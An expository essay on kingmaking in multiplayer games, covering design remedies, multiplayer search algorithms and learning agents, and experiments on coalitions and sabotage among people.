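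The calculation assumes that the rival understands why the player punished it, backs off by the same amount in every later game and doesn't retaliate. In practice, the rival will back off only if it gains less from the attacks than it loses from the punishment. The formula also leaves out the third player, who benefits from the punishment and may help the player in return. Finally, it assumes that a rival that forgets the player in one game can still recognise it in the next. If forgetting were permanent, the total would become q·d·g/(1 − q·d), and q would have to exceed about 0.89.

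For a strict kingmaker who cares only about winning, k is zero, so any chance of being recognised later makes revenge worthwhile. Revenge by a player who cannot win is therefore weak evidence of irrational spite if the players have lasting pseudonyms. If they get new pseudonyms for every game and have no recognisable style, q is zero and deterrence in later games can't explain the revenge. Knowing which game is the last also matters less for a kingmaker. In that game, a punishment that lowers the punisher's own chance of winning brings no future benefit, so the threat of it is no longer credible. A kingmaker can still carry out the threat because it has no chance of winning to lose.

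### A flaw, a skill or a duty

Board gamers disagree about what a player who cannot win ought to do. Many regard kingmaking as a flaw in a game's design. Skeleton Code Machine's *Is kingmaking a problem to be solved?* recounts that the designer Lewis Pulsipher calls it the "petty diplomacy" problem, because a player who expects to lose picks the winner arbitrarily. Part of the objection is that a leader who has played skillfully for five hours can lose because the kingmaker is friends with another player, and no better move would have prevented it. Duncan adds that the winner may find the victory hollow. Kingmaking also affects play long before the end, since players may avoid attacking anyone for fear of revenge. According to Duncan, the problem is worst in games without luck or hidden information, because a kingmaker can see exactly what each move will do.

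Cole Wehrle, the designer of *Root*, takes the opposite view. He answered the complaint that *Root* has a kingmaking problem by saying that "it is the kingmaking problem". Wehrle sees a game as a medium through which players interact, and alliances, betrayals and old grudges as part of the story they create. This also suggests an answer to the objection about skill. If everyone knows that losers can choose the winner, then keeping potential losers on your side is part of what the game tests, and a leader who has made enemies has played badly. The Thoughtful Gamer's *Losing Propositions Kingmaking As A Design Challenge* agrees up to a point that political manoeuvring is a skill. The argument is weaker when the choice depends on a friendship from outside the game, because good play could not have earned that support. Wehrle also wants players to know in advance that they are agreeing to a game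 with kingmaking, which can feel like a cruel joke if it comes without warning.

A third view is that a losing player should keep trying to do as well as possible. Its main attraction is that it makes the losing player predictable. Opponents can work out what a player who wants second place will do without knowing whom that player likes, and the leader can defend against those moves. Having this goal also gives a losing player a reason to keep playing seriously.

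Players have to agree on what "as well as possible" means. The Thoughtful Gamer points out that the move that earns the most points may be an all-out attack on the player in second place, which secures the leader's win. Trying to finish higher has a similar effect, because it encourages attacks on the players just above. The Thoughtful Gamer's compromise is to maximise points while trying not to pick the winner deliberately, but a player can't always do both. The duty to do as well as possible gives no guidance to a player who is certain to come last, such as the weakest gladiator when he has to fight first.

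### Remedies and the incentives they create

The simplest remedy is to remove the choice. Under the Stop-Next rule, which dates from 2002, a player must stop the next player from winning on the next turn if any move can do so. In the Yavalath position where Black decides whether White or Red wins, the rule requires Black to block Red, so White wins.

Players can exploit the rule. Duncan describes a position in Chromatix, a game in which three players share stones of three colours and try to connect their own sides of the board. Pink arranges the position so that both opponents are one move from letting someone win. Maroon threatens to connect, so the rule forces Grey to block, and the only stone Grey can use completes Pink's connection, as Pink planned. Duncan regards this as an improvement because everyone can see the forced move in advance. But the rule applies only one turn ahead, so a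 player may still set up a win for the next player on a later turn, or for the third player straight away.

Stop-Next can also hurt the player who obeys it. In Alaric, a territory game, Duncan shows a position in which White can let Red win and finish second. The rule requires White to stop Red, after which Black captures everything and White ties for last. Duncan and two colleagues therefore added an exception for when blocking would let the third player win at once and lower the blocker's rank. They did not try to cover longer sequences of moves, because players would have to prove to one another what was going to happen.

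A much older idea is to require revenge. Around 1950 John McCarthy, playing games with John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, proposed that a player who cannot win should hurt whoever has hurt them most. This gives the leader a reason to treat weaker players gently. But players may disagree about who did the most damage or which move counts as adequate revenge. Duncan thinks revenge works better as etiquette than as a rule.

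Rewarding players by finishing place makes second place worth competing for, but it can also let a player who is certain to win decide who comes second, which Duncan calls princemaking. In an example from Feedback Morro, a game about building lines of stones, White has secured first place and can make either Black or Red second by choosing which corner to block. If lower places carry prizes, White's choice matters to Black and Red, who may offer favours for it. Duncan's solution is to freeze a player who is certain to win and let the others finish without interference.

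Designers can instead change which players win. *An Extension of the Normal Play Convention to N-Player Combinatorial Games* (2019) considers games in which the first player unable to move loses and everyone else wins. In Nim with heaps of one and two, the first player can now guarantee a win by taking the larger heap, since the second player must take the last counter and the third has no move. But if the first player mistakenly takes the single counter, the second player can choose which of the others loses. That choice still falls to a player whose own result doesn't depend on it, but under this rule that player is certain to win.

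Another option is to keep players from falling hopelessly behind. Feedback Morro gives the leader one stone per turn, second place two and third place three. In *Kemet*, the player with the fewest points can choose the order of play in the next round. This advantage is so strong that players compete for it, and being behind at the right moment becomes part of a plan to win.

Hidden or uncertain scores make it harder for players to know that they are choosing the winner. The Thoughtful Gamer contrasts *Dominant Species*, where much of the scoring happens at the end and the board can change a lot in one round, with *Eclipse*, where players can estimate the totals fairly easily and plan their last turns around them. Hidden or uncertain scores also give players an incentive to sandbag, or conceal how well they are doing. Hiding scores does little to prevent favouritism, because a player who wants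 to help a friend still knows whom to help, even if they may not know whether the help will be decisive. To prevent favouritism, the organiser has to hide the players' names, as some auctioneers hide the names of bidders.

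## Game programs and trained agents with several rivals

A program has to choose a move even when nothing in the game gives it a reason to favour one rival over another. Programs that search ahead break the tie with a fixed rule, which the programmer may have chosen only for speed. Programs that learn by trial and error develop habits in training that can depend on which rivals they faced.

### Two ways to search one tree

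Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, use a small example with three players. Player 1 moves to position a, b or c, and player 2 then goes left or right. The program stops looking ahead at that point and estimates the scores of players 1, 2 and 3, in that order:

| Player 1 moves to | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 3, 5) | (6, 1, 3) |
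| b | (6, 4, 0) | (3, 5, 2) |
| c | (6, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 5) |

The maxⁿ method, which Luckhardt and Irani published in 1986, works backwards from these scores. According to Korf's *Multi-player Alpha-beta Pruning*, it assumes that each player tries to maximise its own return and is indifferent to everyone else's. At a, player 2 gets 3 by going left and 1 by going right, so it goes left and the position is worth (1, 3, 5). At b, player 2 gets 4 by going left and 5 by going right, so it goes right and the position is worth (3, 5, 2). At c, player 2 gets 4 either way. Programs traditionally break such ties to the left because this lets them skip more of the tree, so c is worth (6, 4, 0). Player 1 would get 1 at a, 3 at b and 6 at c, so it moves to c.

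Paranoid search assumes instead that all the other players work together to minimize the searching player's score, so player 2's own score no longer matters. Player 2 can hold player 1 to a score of 1 at a, 3 at b and 1 at c, so player 1 moves to b.

This assumption turns the game into a contest between two sides. The program can then use alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result, and look further ahead in the same time. But the assumption also makes the program too cautious. Moving to b guarantees player 1 three points, but player 2 can then take five. If only the highest score wins, player 1 has given up its chance of winning at c and loses with three points.

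### The tie that picks a winner

Under that scoring, player 2 is a strict kingmaker at c. If it chooses left, player 1 wins, and if it chooses right, player 3 wins. Player 2 comes second either way, so even a prize for second place would give it no reason to prefer one move over the other.

The tie-breaking rule settles it, and also affects player 1's move. If the program breaks ties to the right, c is worth (1, 4, 5) and player 1 does better at b, where player 2 wins. Player 3 can also win, if player 1 moves to c expecting player 2 to go left and player 2 goes right. Sturtevant (2013), in *Lecture 8*, notes that each tie-breaking rule produces its own equilibrium, and that players who follow different rules may not be in equilibrium.

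"Left" here means earlier in the program's list of moves. In Sturtevant's version of maxⁿ, a later move replaces an earlier one only if its score is strictly higher. If such a program listed its possible attacks by seat number, it would break ties by attacking the lowest-numbered seat, which an observer could easily mistake for a grudge against that player.

Newer search methods also break ties without regard to the rivals' interests. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) introduces a version of maxⁿ that keeps extending the most promising line of play rather than searching every line to the same depth. Over eight games, with ten seconds per move, it performed better on average than ordinary maxⁿ, paranoid search and several other methods. When two moves are equally good for the player making them, it prefers the one that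 the search has already tried more often.

Sturtevant and Bowling address this by keeping both outcomes of a tie. Their soft-maxⁿ passes both (6, 4, 0) and (1, 4, 5) up from c, which shows that player 1 could get either 6 or 1 there. They choose the move with the highest average, which is still c, at 3.5 compared with 3 for b. A program designed to avoid the worst case would choose b.

They also measured how much a wrong assumption about an opponent's aims reduces a program's wins, using a three-player version of the card game Spades with all cards visible. Players bid on how many tricks they will take, and lose points if they exceed their bids too often. One type of program took as many tricks as it could, while a more careful type tried not to exceed its bid. The careful type won 75% of games when each type modeled the other's aim correctly, but only 44% when each assumed that the other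 shared its own. When only the careful type was wrong, it won 53.5%. That rose to 68.5% when it used soft-maxⁿ and assumed only that opponents wanted to make their bids.

A program can narrow down an opponent's aims by ruling out those that don't fit the opponent's moves. In Sturtevant and Bowling's tests, the hardest type to rule out was one that made its own bid and then tried to make others miss theirs, because its play could look like that of either of the other two types. Sturtevant and Bowling also point out that no set of moves can fully separate a preference from indifference, since some tie-breaking rule could always explain the choice. The same problem arises when trying to detect favouritism in a kingmaker's move.

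### MP-Mix and the cost of attacking the leader

Neither maxⁿ nor paranoid search makes a program go out of its way to stop a rival who is about to win. Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus (2009), in *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, argue that it should in games with a single winner, even at some cost to its own position, because coming second is worth no more than coming last. Their program, MP-Mix, estimates every player's score before each move and calculates L, the lead of the top player over the second. It then follows this rule:

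- If the program itself is ahead and L is at least a threshold T_d, it uses paranoid search, since the others now have a reason to gang up on it.
- If a rival is ahead and L is at least a threshold T_o, it attacks that rival.
- Otherwise it uses maxⁿ.

The calculation doesn't include the players further back. Zuckerman and colleagues reason that if the top two are close, they will weaken each other without help.

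When MP-Mix attacks, it assumes that the other players will maximise their own scores and picks the move that minimises its target's score. In the tree above, player 1 would attack player 2 by moving to a, where player 2 gets only 3, but player 1 gets 1 and player 3 wins.

The clearest test of this rule used Hearts, a card game for four in which players try to avoid penalty points and a tournament ends once someone reaches 100. Each program in the table played 500 tournaments against three maxⁿ programs, with a threshold of 20 for whichever parts of the rule were switched on:

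| Program | Attacks a clear leader | Defends a clear lead | Tournaments won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MP-Mix | Yes | Yes | 32% |
| Defence only | No | Yes | 28% |
| maxⁿ | No | No | 23% |
| Paranoid search throughout | No | Always | 20% |
| Attack only | Yes | No | 16% |

Four equally good players would each win 25% of the time. A player that attacked the leader and never defended did worse than one that ignored who was leading. Zuckerman and colleagues explain that the attacker weakened both itself and the leader while the other two players advanced. The attacker was in effect an unintentional kingmaker in the wide sense.

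That explanation can't be complete, because the full version attacks under the same condition and won twice as often. Adding defence to plain maxⁿ raised its win rate by only about 5 percentage points. The results also don't firmly establish that attacking helps a program that also defends, because with 500 tournaments each, a gap like the one between 28% and 32% would arise by chance about one time in six.

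MP-Mix won by its largest margins with its attacks switched off. In 1,200 Hearts tournaments with random line-ups, this defence-only version won 43% of the tournaments it played in, compared with 38% for maxⁿ and 34% for paranoid search. In 750 games of the board game Risk, each played by two copies of each of the same three programs, the MP-Mix pair won 43%, the paranoid pair 30% and the maxⁿ pair 27%.

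Zuckerman and colleagues switched on MP-Mix's attacks in a second set of 750 Risk games. MP-Mix won 27% of the games against five different opponents, and the runner-up, a program built on expert knowledge, won 20%. No defence-only version of MP-Mix played in this set, so the contribution of the attacks is unknown.

They suspect that MP-Mix helps more in games where players can affect each other more. To measure this influence, they estimated the share of positions in which a player's choice of move can change a rival's estimated score. The share was about 35% in Hearts and 85% in Risk, and would be zero in Bingo. Two games are too few to test the idea properly.

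MP-Mix picks its targets by estimated score alone, so swapping two players' names would not redirect its attacks.

### Learners that cannot form an alliance

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Hughes and colleagues found that agents trained separately in this way are bad at forming alliances, even when both members would benefit.

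In their game Odd One Out, three players each pick one of two actions. A player who differs from both of the others takes the whole prize, and if all three match, each gets a third. Suppose player 1 always repeats the same action, and player 2 matches it with probability p. Player 3's expected reward is then

p/3 for matching player 1, and p for not matching.

Not matching player 1 is always three times as good, so players 2 and 3 both learn to stop matching. Players 2 and 3 then choose the same action, which makes player 1 the odd one out every time and leaves them with nothing. If each had matched player 1 three quarters of the time, they would have averaged 3/8 of the prize each.

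A longer game, Gifting, has the same problem. Each of three players starts with five chips and on every turn must give one to another player or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and tied players share the prize. Two players who swap all their chips get half the prize each, but each is tempted to accept gifts and give none. Three learners quickly stopped giving and tied, with a third of the prize each.

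Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's gifts. The copied learner learned to give, and the pair shut out the third player. Once that player could not win, throwing chips away no longer earned it anything, and its actions began to fluctuate at random. The training method includes a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which determines a player's actions when rewards are equal.

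The excluded player was in a kingmaker's position, since one extra chip from it would have broken the tie between the other two. Hughes and colleagues were not studying kingmaking, but their result suggests that this kind of training leaves a kingmaker choosing between the two rivals almost at random.

Contracts made alliances possible without a copying program. When two agents could sign binding agreements to swap chips and the third could not, the pair consistently excluded it. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the pair. Contracts enforced by a penalty also worked, but only after Hughes and colleagues made the agents propose some contracts at random during training. Otherwise, agents that were still playing badly would have broken their contracts, been penalized and learned never to sign.

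### How a policy comes to depend on identity

The simplest way for a policy to depend on identity is through an identifier in the agent's observations. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a fighting game in which each agent observes the ID number, health and position of every other agent. If number 3 always belonged to the same weak learner, training could make the other agents more likely to attack number 3, and they might keep doing so after a stronger agent took over the number.

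A fixed set of training partners can have a similar effect without any identifier. The policy adapts to the partners' habits, and if they always sit in the same places, the seat identifies the partner. In *ColosseumRL*, Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues (2019) trained agents for Tron, a four-player game in which players trap each other behind walls. The two agents that did best in a tournament had trained only against a simple hand-written program, and they beat agents that had trained against copies of themselves. The tournament also included three versions of the hand-written program, so familiarity with it may have helped them.

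An agent that remembers past moves can recognise rivals within a game. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) describes a training method that encourages agents to use memory this way. In each training game, random groups of agents share rewards in random proportions. Each agent gets only a noisy reading of who shares with whom, so it has to judge from the others' behaviour whether they are friends. In the tests that follow, each agent plays only for its own reward.

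One of Baker's experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Three agents took turns playing it in pairs while everyone watched. Each had a visible identity code of 16 numbers, which Baker redrew for every game. In one test, an agent watched a rival play and faced it only on the last turn. The agent defected more often against a rival that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated. Agents that had known their relationships for certain during training never learned to do this.

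Oasis is a simulated world with three agents and enough food for two. Agents can attack each other, and those that die return after a delay. Among ordinary selfish learners, deaths were spread fairly evenly. After Baker's training, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, which Baker takes as a sign that the other two had formed a coalition. This isn't kingmaking, because Oasis rewards each agent for staying alive and has no winner, and both members of the pair benefit from excluding the third.

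Baker varied how much the agents knew about their relationships, but not whether they could tell each other apart. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that, though with only two players. Their agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, half of them against another learner and half against simple strategies drawn at random. Agents that had to infer the type of opponent from its moves learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that were told the type at the start learned to defect, as did agents that trained only against another learner.

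Weis and colleagues argue that an agent without a label identifying its opponent has to adapt during the game, which lets the opponent pressure it into cooperating. When two learners both apply this pressure, they end up cooperating. In their account, a label removes the need to adapt, which is why knowing the opponent's identity made agents less cooperative. It is unclear whether the same would happen with a third player, since the other two could cooperate against it.

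Agents can also treat their own kind differently without having any preference for it. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) presents a learning rule called DUOS, trained partly against copies of itself. A DUOS agent draws a simpler learner into cooperating and then exploits it, but cooperates with a copy of itself. In a contest among two DUOS agents and one simpler learner, similar behaviour could look like favouritism or collusion.

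Shuffling prevents some of these habits. Hughes and colleagues assigned seats at random in every game, so their agents could not learn to favour a seat because of who usually sat there. Baker's agents could not learn to favour a particular identity code, because it meant nothing outside the current game. But both kinds of agent had memory, so they could still have recognised a training partner with a distinctive style. An agent that trains only against copies of its current self has no particular partner to favour.

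### Diplomacy and hidden machines

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who win territory by making alliances and often by breaking them. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages and can show that they want an alliance only through their moves. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) trained a program by repeatedly finding good replies to earlier policies. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) trained a program while keeping its play close to that of people. Such a program might also pick up people's habits about whom to attack, whether or not those habits help it win.

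Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy and negotiates with people in ordinary language. In the original study, the researchers asked players only after the games whether any of their opponents had been a computer. Hiding the program matters in Diplomacy because players who don't suspect a rival is a program can't gang up on it for being one.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes games in which people knew beforehand that a computer was playing and had to guess which opponents were human. Cicero could no longer pass as a person, but it still won 20 of 24 games (83%). It had an advantage in numbers, because each game had only two to four people and Cicero played all the other seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won between 43% and 71% of the games. The number of wins does not show whether people attacked the players they took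 for machines, or whether the copies of Cicero went easy on each other.

### Whom trained agents attack

Researchers usually record how well each trained agent does, but not which rivals it harms. Shmakov and colleagues point out that three-player tic-tac-toe contains kingmaker positions and recommend the game as a challenge for learning agents. But their experiments used Tron, and in a tournament of 25,000 games they recorded the order in which players crashed, not who had trapped whom. Fanti recorded how many kills each agent or team made, but not the victims.

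No reinforcement-learning study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whom agents attack in a contest of three or more, or to isolate kingmaking. Three-player tic-tac-toe would be a simple place to start. In Shmakov and colleagues' version, the winner gets 1 and both losers get −1, so an agent that can no longer win gets the same reward whichever rival it helps. Its choice might be random, like that of the excluded player in Gifting, or might carry over from similar positions in which it could still win. If the agent consistently favoured one opponent even after the experimenter shuffled the seats and the order of moves, this would be evidence that it recognised that opponent by its play.

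## What people do when they know their rivals

Most studies of trained agents do not record which rival each player acts against, but psychologists and economists have long done so. Some of their earliest experiments gave three people unequal strengths and let any two join forces.

### Two against the strongest

In 1957 the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff reported on a game in which players of unequal weight could form alliances. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) describes a board game from the same series of experiments. Each player draws a counter marked with a weight, such as 4, 3 or 2. The experimenter rolls one die, and everyone moves by the roll times their own weight, so the player with 4 wins if nobody forms an alliance. But any two players can combine their counters and move by the sum of their weights, once they agree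 how to divide the 100 points for winning. They can't back out until the game ends. Since 3 + 2 is more than 4, any pair beats the player left out, even if that player has the 4.

*On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) gives a mathematical restatement of rival theories by the sociologists Theodore Caplow and William Gamson about who should join whom. Caplow assumed that people want to control as many of the others as possible. An alliance controls the outsider, and within it the stronger partner controls the weaker. The player with 3 therefore wants to join the player with 2, to control both of the others. The player with 4 would control both others in either alliance, and the player with 2 would control only the outsider in either, so neither has a preference. Caplow's theory thus predicts that the weakest player will be in the winning alliance, but not which of the other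 two will be the partner.

Gamson assumed that people expect a share of the prize in proportion to what they bring, and look for the alliance in which that share is largest:

| Alliance | Share of the stronger partner | Share of the weaker partner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 4 and 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 40% |

Gamson's theory predicts that the players with 3 and 2 will ally and exclude the strongest player, because each does best with the other.

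Vinacke and Gullickson compared children and adolescents with 60 groups of students from an earlier experiment. Among the students, the two weaker players allied more often than chance would predict in 73% of the men's groups and 67% of the women's. Alliances that included the strongest player were more common than chance would predict in only 7% of each.

Gamson's arithmetic may not explain this, though. In 60% of the women's groups, partners always split the points equally. A player who expects half the prize from any partner has no reason to prefer a weak one, yet the women shut out the strongest player almost as often as the men did. They may have expected the strongest player to demand more than half, or they may not have wanted to help someone who was already ahead.

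Some players allied against the strongest player even when they could not win. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the player with 3 beats the other two combined. Among 14- to 16-year-olds, the two weak players still allied more often than chance in 80% of the boys' groups and 88% of the girls'. Vinacke and Gullickson suggest that they either misunderstood the weights or wanted to show solidarity. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, any alliance wins, and the youngest girls, aged seven and eight, showed no clear preference for the weaker partner. Vinacke and Gullickson note that this may be the more realistic view of the game.

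The players drew new weights for each game, so no one was always the strongest, which makes these experiments a reasonable test of how people react to strength. However, there were only ten groups of each sex at the younger ages, and they played only for points. The same three people also played together repeatedly, so some alliances may have been formed in return for earlier ones.

Coalitions also depend on how the strong player became strong. In *Equity and the formation of revolutionary and conservative coalitions in triads* (1975), the experimenters gave some participants resources for a bargaining game according to their work on an earlier task. In these groups the strong tended to ally against the weak. When participants had not worked, or had already been paid for their work, the weak tended to ally against the strong as usual. A contestant who has visibly earned a lead may therefore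 face less hostility than one who was lucky.

In *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, Tremewan (2010) grouped participants by which paintings they preferred. Three participants with equal power then divided a sum of money by majority vote. When two came from one group and the third from the other, the third earned significantly less, largely because the other two more often split the money between themselves.

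The labels clearly changed who lost, but this doesn't establish that people liked their own group more. Any two players could have shut out the third, and the labels made one pair stand out. A player in that pair who cares only about money could follow the label just because the other is likely to follow it too. Tremewan leaves both explanations open.

### Why the ablest attract the most sabotage

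Economists study a similar problem in firms, where several employees compete for one promotion. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) concludes that abler employees suffer more sabotage, and that the ablest may not have the best chance of promotion. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) shows how sabotage can make everyone's chances equal.

In the simplest version of Münster's model, each contestant's output is their effort, minus the sabotage they receive, plus luck, and the highest output wins. Suppose contestant 1 can sabotage a strong rival, 2, or a weak one, 3. Sabotaging one rival helps only if contestant 1 also beats the other. Contestant 1 is more likely to beat 3 than 2, so sabotaging 2 is more likely to help.

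To put this in symbols, let d₂ and d₃ be contestant 1's expected leads over the two rivals, adjusted for contestant 1's own luck. Let F(d) be the chance of beating a rival from a lead of d, and f(d) the amount by which a slightly larger lead raises that chance. The benefit of sabotage is then proportional to

f(d₂)F(d₃) against rival 2, and f(d₃)F(d₂) against rival 3.

Münster assumes that f(d)/F(d) falls as the lead d grows, which is true of most common distributions of luck. The lead over the strong rival, d₂, is smaller than the lead over the weak one, d₃, so sabotaging the strong rival helps more.

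Now suppose sabotage takes the same effort whoever the victim is. If rival 2 is still more likely to win than rival 3, contestant 1 can do better by moving a little sabotage from rival 3 to rival 2. If everyone sabotages both rivals, they stop adjusting only when all three have the same chance of winning.

A numerical example shows how far this can go. Let each contestant's cost be k/2 × (effort² + total sabotage²), where k is 1 for two strong contestants and 2 for a weak one. Suppose that the prize is large enough for one extra unit of output to be worth 10 when chances are equal. Each contestant works until another unit of effort would cost 10, which means an effort of 10 for the strong and 5 for the weak. Raising one's own output by a unit has the same effect as lowering both rivals' outputs by a unit, so lowering just one of them is worth 5. The strong therefore carry out 5 units of sabotage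 each, and the weak contestant 2.5:

| | First strong contestant | Second strong contestant | Weak contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Sabotage carried out | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sabotage received | 5.83 | 5.83 | 0.83 |
| Expected output | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total cost | 62.5 | 62.5 | 31.25 |

The strong contestants put in twice as much as the weak one for the same chance of winning. Münster points out that the most able people may therefore decide not to compete.

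This levelling has limits. If the weak contestant's costs are more than two and a half times the strong contestant's, nobody sabotages the weak contestant, who still has the lowest chance of winning. Münster also finds that sabotage by the other contestants can narrow the gap between two rivals but not reverse it, whereas in a truel the worst shot can become the favourite. Chen's model allows a reversal because some contestants may be better at sabotage than at productive work.

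The model determines how much sabotage each contestant receives in total, but not who it comes from. In the example, each strong contestant could direct 4.58 units at the other and 0.42 at the weak one, while the weak contestant divides its sabotage equally, but many other arrangements give the same totals. A contestant could therefore choose victims out of dislike without being worse off, provided that the others adjusted their sabotage to keep the totals the same.

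Contestants may also attract heavy sabotage because they are easy to harm, rather than because they are strong. Münster considers contestants who are vulnerable in this way, perhaps because they are new and depend on colleagues for information. If two contestants put in the same effort, the one who is easier to harm receives more sabotage and is less likely to win. This fits psychological research on workplace bullying, which finds that some victims are unusually conscientious and others are vulnerable.

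### Testing sabotage in the laboratory

In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (2004), later published as *Sabotage in Corporate Contests* (2007), Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues tested whom people sabotage when they know their rivals' abilities. They put 180 students into groups of three that stayed together for 30 rounds. Players could recognise each other from round to round by colour, and in most groups everyone knew who was a "favourite", with low costs of effort, and who was an "underdog", whose costs were 40% higher.

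In each round, players first decided separately whether to raise each rival's costs. They then saw everyone's new costs and chose a number from 0 to 300, with higher numbers costing more. A player's chance of winning was their number divided by the group's total. The winner got 1,500 units of laboratory money and the others got 500, a difference of about €0.83. In half of the groups, players also learned who had sabotaged whom.

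Self-interested players should have sabotaged both rivals every time, but they held back:

| Group | Who sabotaged whom | Saboteur hidden | Saboteur revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal players | One another | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourites the other favourite | 61.2% | 41.8% |
| | Favourites the underdog | 54.5% | 36.3% |
| | Underdog the favourites | 49.5% | 43.2% |
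| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdogs the favourite | 73.7% | 55.7% |
| | Underdogs the other underdog | 66.8% | 41.8% |
| | Favourite the underdogs | 49.8% | 60.7% |

Rivals' strength affected whom people sabotaged, but less than the theory of promotion tournaments might suggest. When saboteurs were hidden, underdogs attacked a lone favourite slightly more often than they attacked each other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The favourite still suffered significantly more sabotage than the underdogs, partly because favourites sabotaged less than underdogs did. Underdogs attacked favourites much less when they faced two of them, which Harbring and colleagues interpret as resignation.

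The sabotage did not make the chances equal. A lone favourite won 43% of rounds, compared with 28% for each underdog. This doesn't refute Münster's model, because its contestants can choose any amount of sabotage, while each player in the experiment could only sabotage a rival or not. Even if everyone had sabotaged both rivals and then chosen their numbers in their own best interest, the favourite would have won about 47% of rounds.

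Revealing the saboteurs reduced sabotage in unequal groups but not in groups of equals. The reduction came from whichever type had two members in the group. When one of two favourites in a group suffered a single act of sabotage, they attacked both rivals 46% of the time if the saboteur was hidden and 21% if the saboteur was known. Hiding the saboteur seems to have led contestants to attack bystanders for what someone else had done.

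When saboteurs were revealed, players were also more likely to sabotage a rival who had sabotaged them in the previous round. Harbring and colleagues interpret this as retaliation, but some of it could be persistence, since two players who always attack each other would produce the same pattern without reacting to anything. Persistence has a harder time explaining the drop in attacks on both rivals, because the two conditions differed only in what players knew.

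The same knowledge had opposite effects on how underdogs and favourites targeted rivals by strength. Underdogs now attacked the favourite significantly more than each other. In groups with two favourites, the favourites no longer distinguished significantly between each other and the underdog. These comparisons are fragile because each condition had only ten groups.

The colours let players hold grudges but carried no reputation from outside the game, so the experiment can't show whether people favour particular identities. The instructions also avoided the word "sabotage" and called the choice an "A" or a "B". In another experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch found that calling such acts sabotage reduced them, so the rates in the table might have been lower if the instructions had used the word.

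### Judo, where nobody chooses the opponent

Sabotage outside the laboratory is usually secret, but some of it is visible in sport. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2012) examined 1,422 fights at the Judo World Championships, before and after a 2009 rule change that let competitors commit one kind of sabotage, breaking an opponent's attack in an unsportsmanlike way, without disadvantage to themselves. They did so much more often after the change. Less qualified fighters were more likely to do it, and more qualified fighters were more likely to be the victims.

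The rule change makes this good evidence that people sabotage more when they lose less by it. It is weaker evidence that they target stronger rivals, because a judo fighter has only one opponent at a time. If weaker fighters commit most of the sabotage, their victims will tend to be stronger even though nobody has chosen a target.

In *Competition penalty*, Chen and Lu (2025) found that observers overestimate how much competitors sabotage each other, because observers focus more on the resources that winning brings than on competitors' wish to appear competent.

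### The Weakest Link

In the television quiz *The Weakest Link*, contestants answer questions to build a shared pot of money. After each round they vote one person out, and each is free to vote against any rival. The last two compete for the whole pot. Contestants therefore have reason to keep strong players early on, when they add to the pot, but to vote them out before the final.

Février and Linnemer (2002), in *Strengths of the "Weakest Link"*, recorded every vote in the 36 episodes broadcast in France in the summer of 2001. The average winner took home about 29,000 francs, or roughly €4,500, far more than most laboratories can offer. The table shows how often the player with the best score in a round went out, and how often that would have happened if players had been eliminated at random:

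| Vote | Players left | Best player out | Expected at random | A worst player out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 4.0 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 5.1 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 7.2 | 23 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 9.0 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 12.0 | 21 |

Players rarely made the expected switch to voting out the best player. Even in the last vote, when three players remained, they voted out the best one in only 5 of 36 episodes, and in two of those all three had answered equally well.

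One reason is that a strong partner can still help build the pot. The last two players have another round in which to add to it, and in France the show tripled what they earned in that round. Suppose a contestant would win 60% of finals against a weak opponent and 40% against a strong one. Keeping the strong opponent raises the contestant's expected winnings only if it makes the final pot more than 50% larger. That is a large increase for one round, so this can't be the whole explanation.

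The voting rules also protect the strongest player. With three players left, the two weaker ones can remove the strongest only if both vote against that player. If only one does, the other two can vote that person out. If each player receives one vote, the strongest decides who leaves. Voting against the weakest is therefore safer unless the two weaker players are each fairly sure the other will vote against the strongest. The host also encourages votes against the weakest by asking the contestants who is not up to standard.

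Février and Linnemer show that voting out the strongest player could ruin the game. If everyone expected it, nobody would want to look strong, so contestants would answer badly from the start and there would be nothing to win. Their model has one equilibrium in which everyone stays silent and another in which everyone answers honestly and votes out the weakest player. The French contestants behaved roughly as in the second.

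Theory is less helpful for predicting individual votes. Yuan studied votes among three players and could construct an equilibrium for each outcome that occurred. The results matched the theory when the players knew who would break a tie, but much less closely when they didn't.

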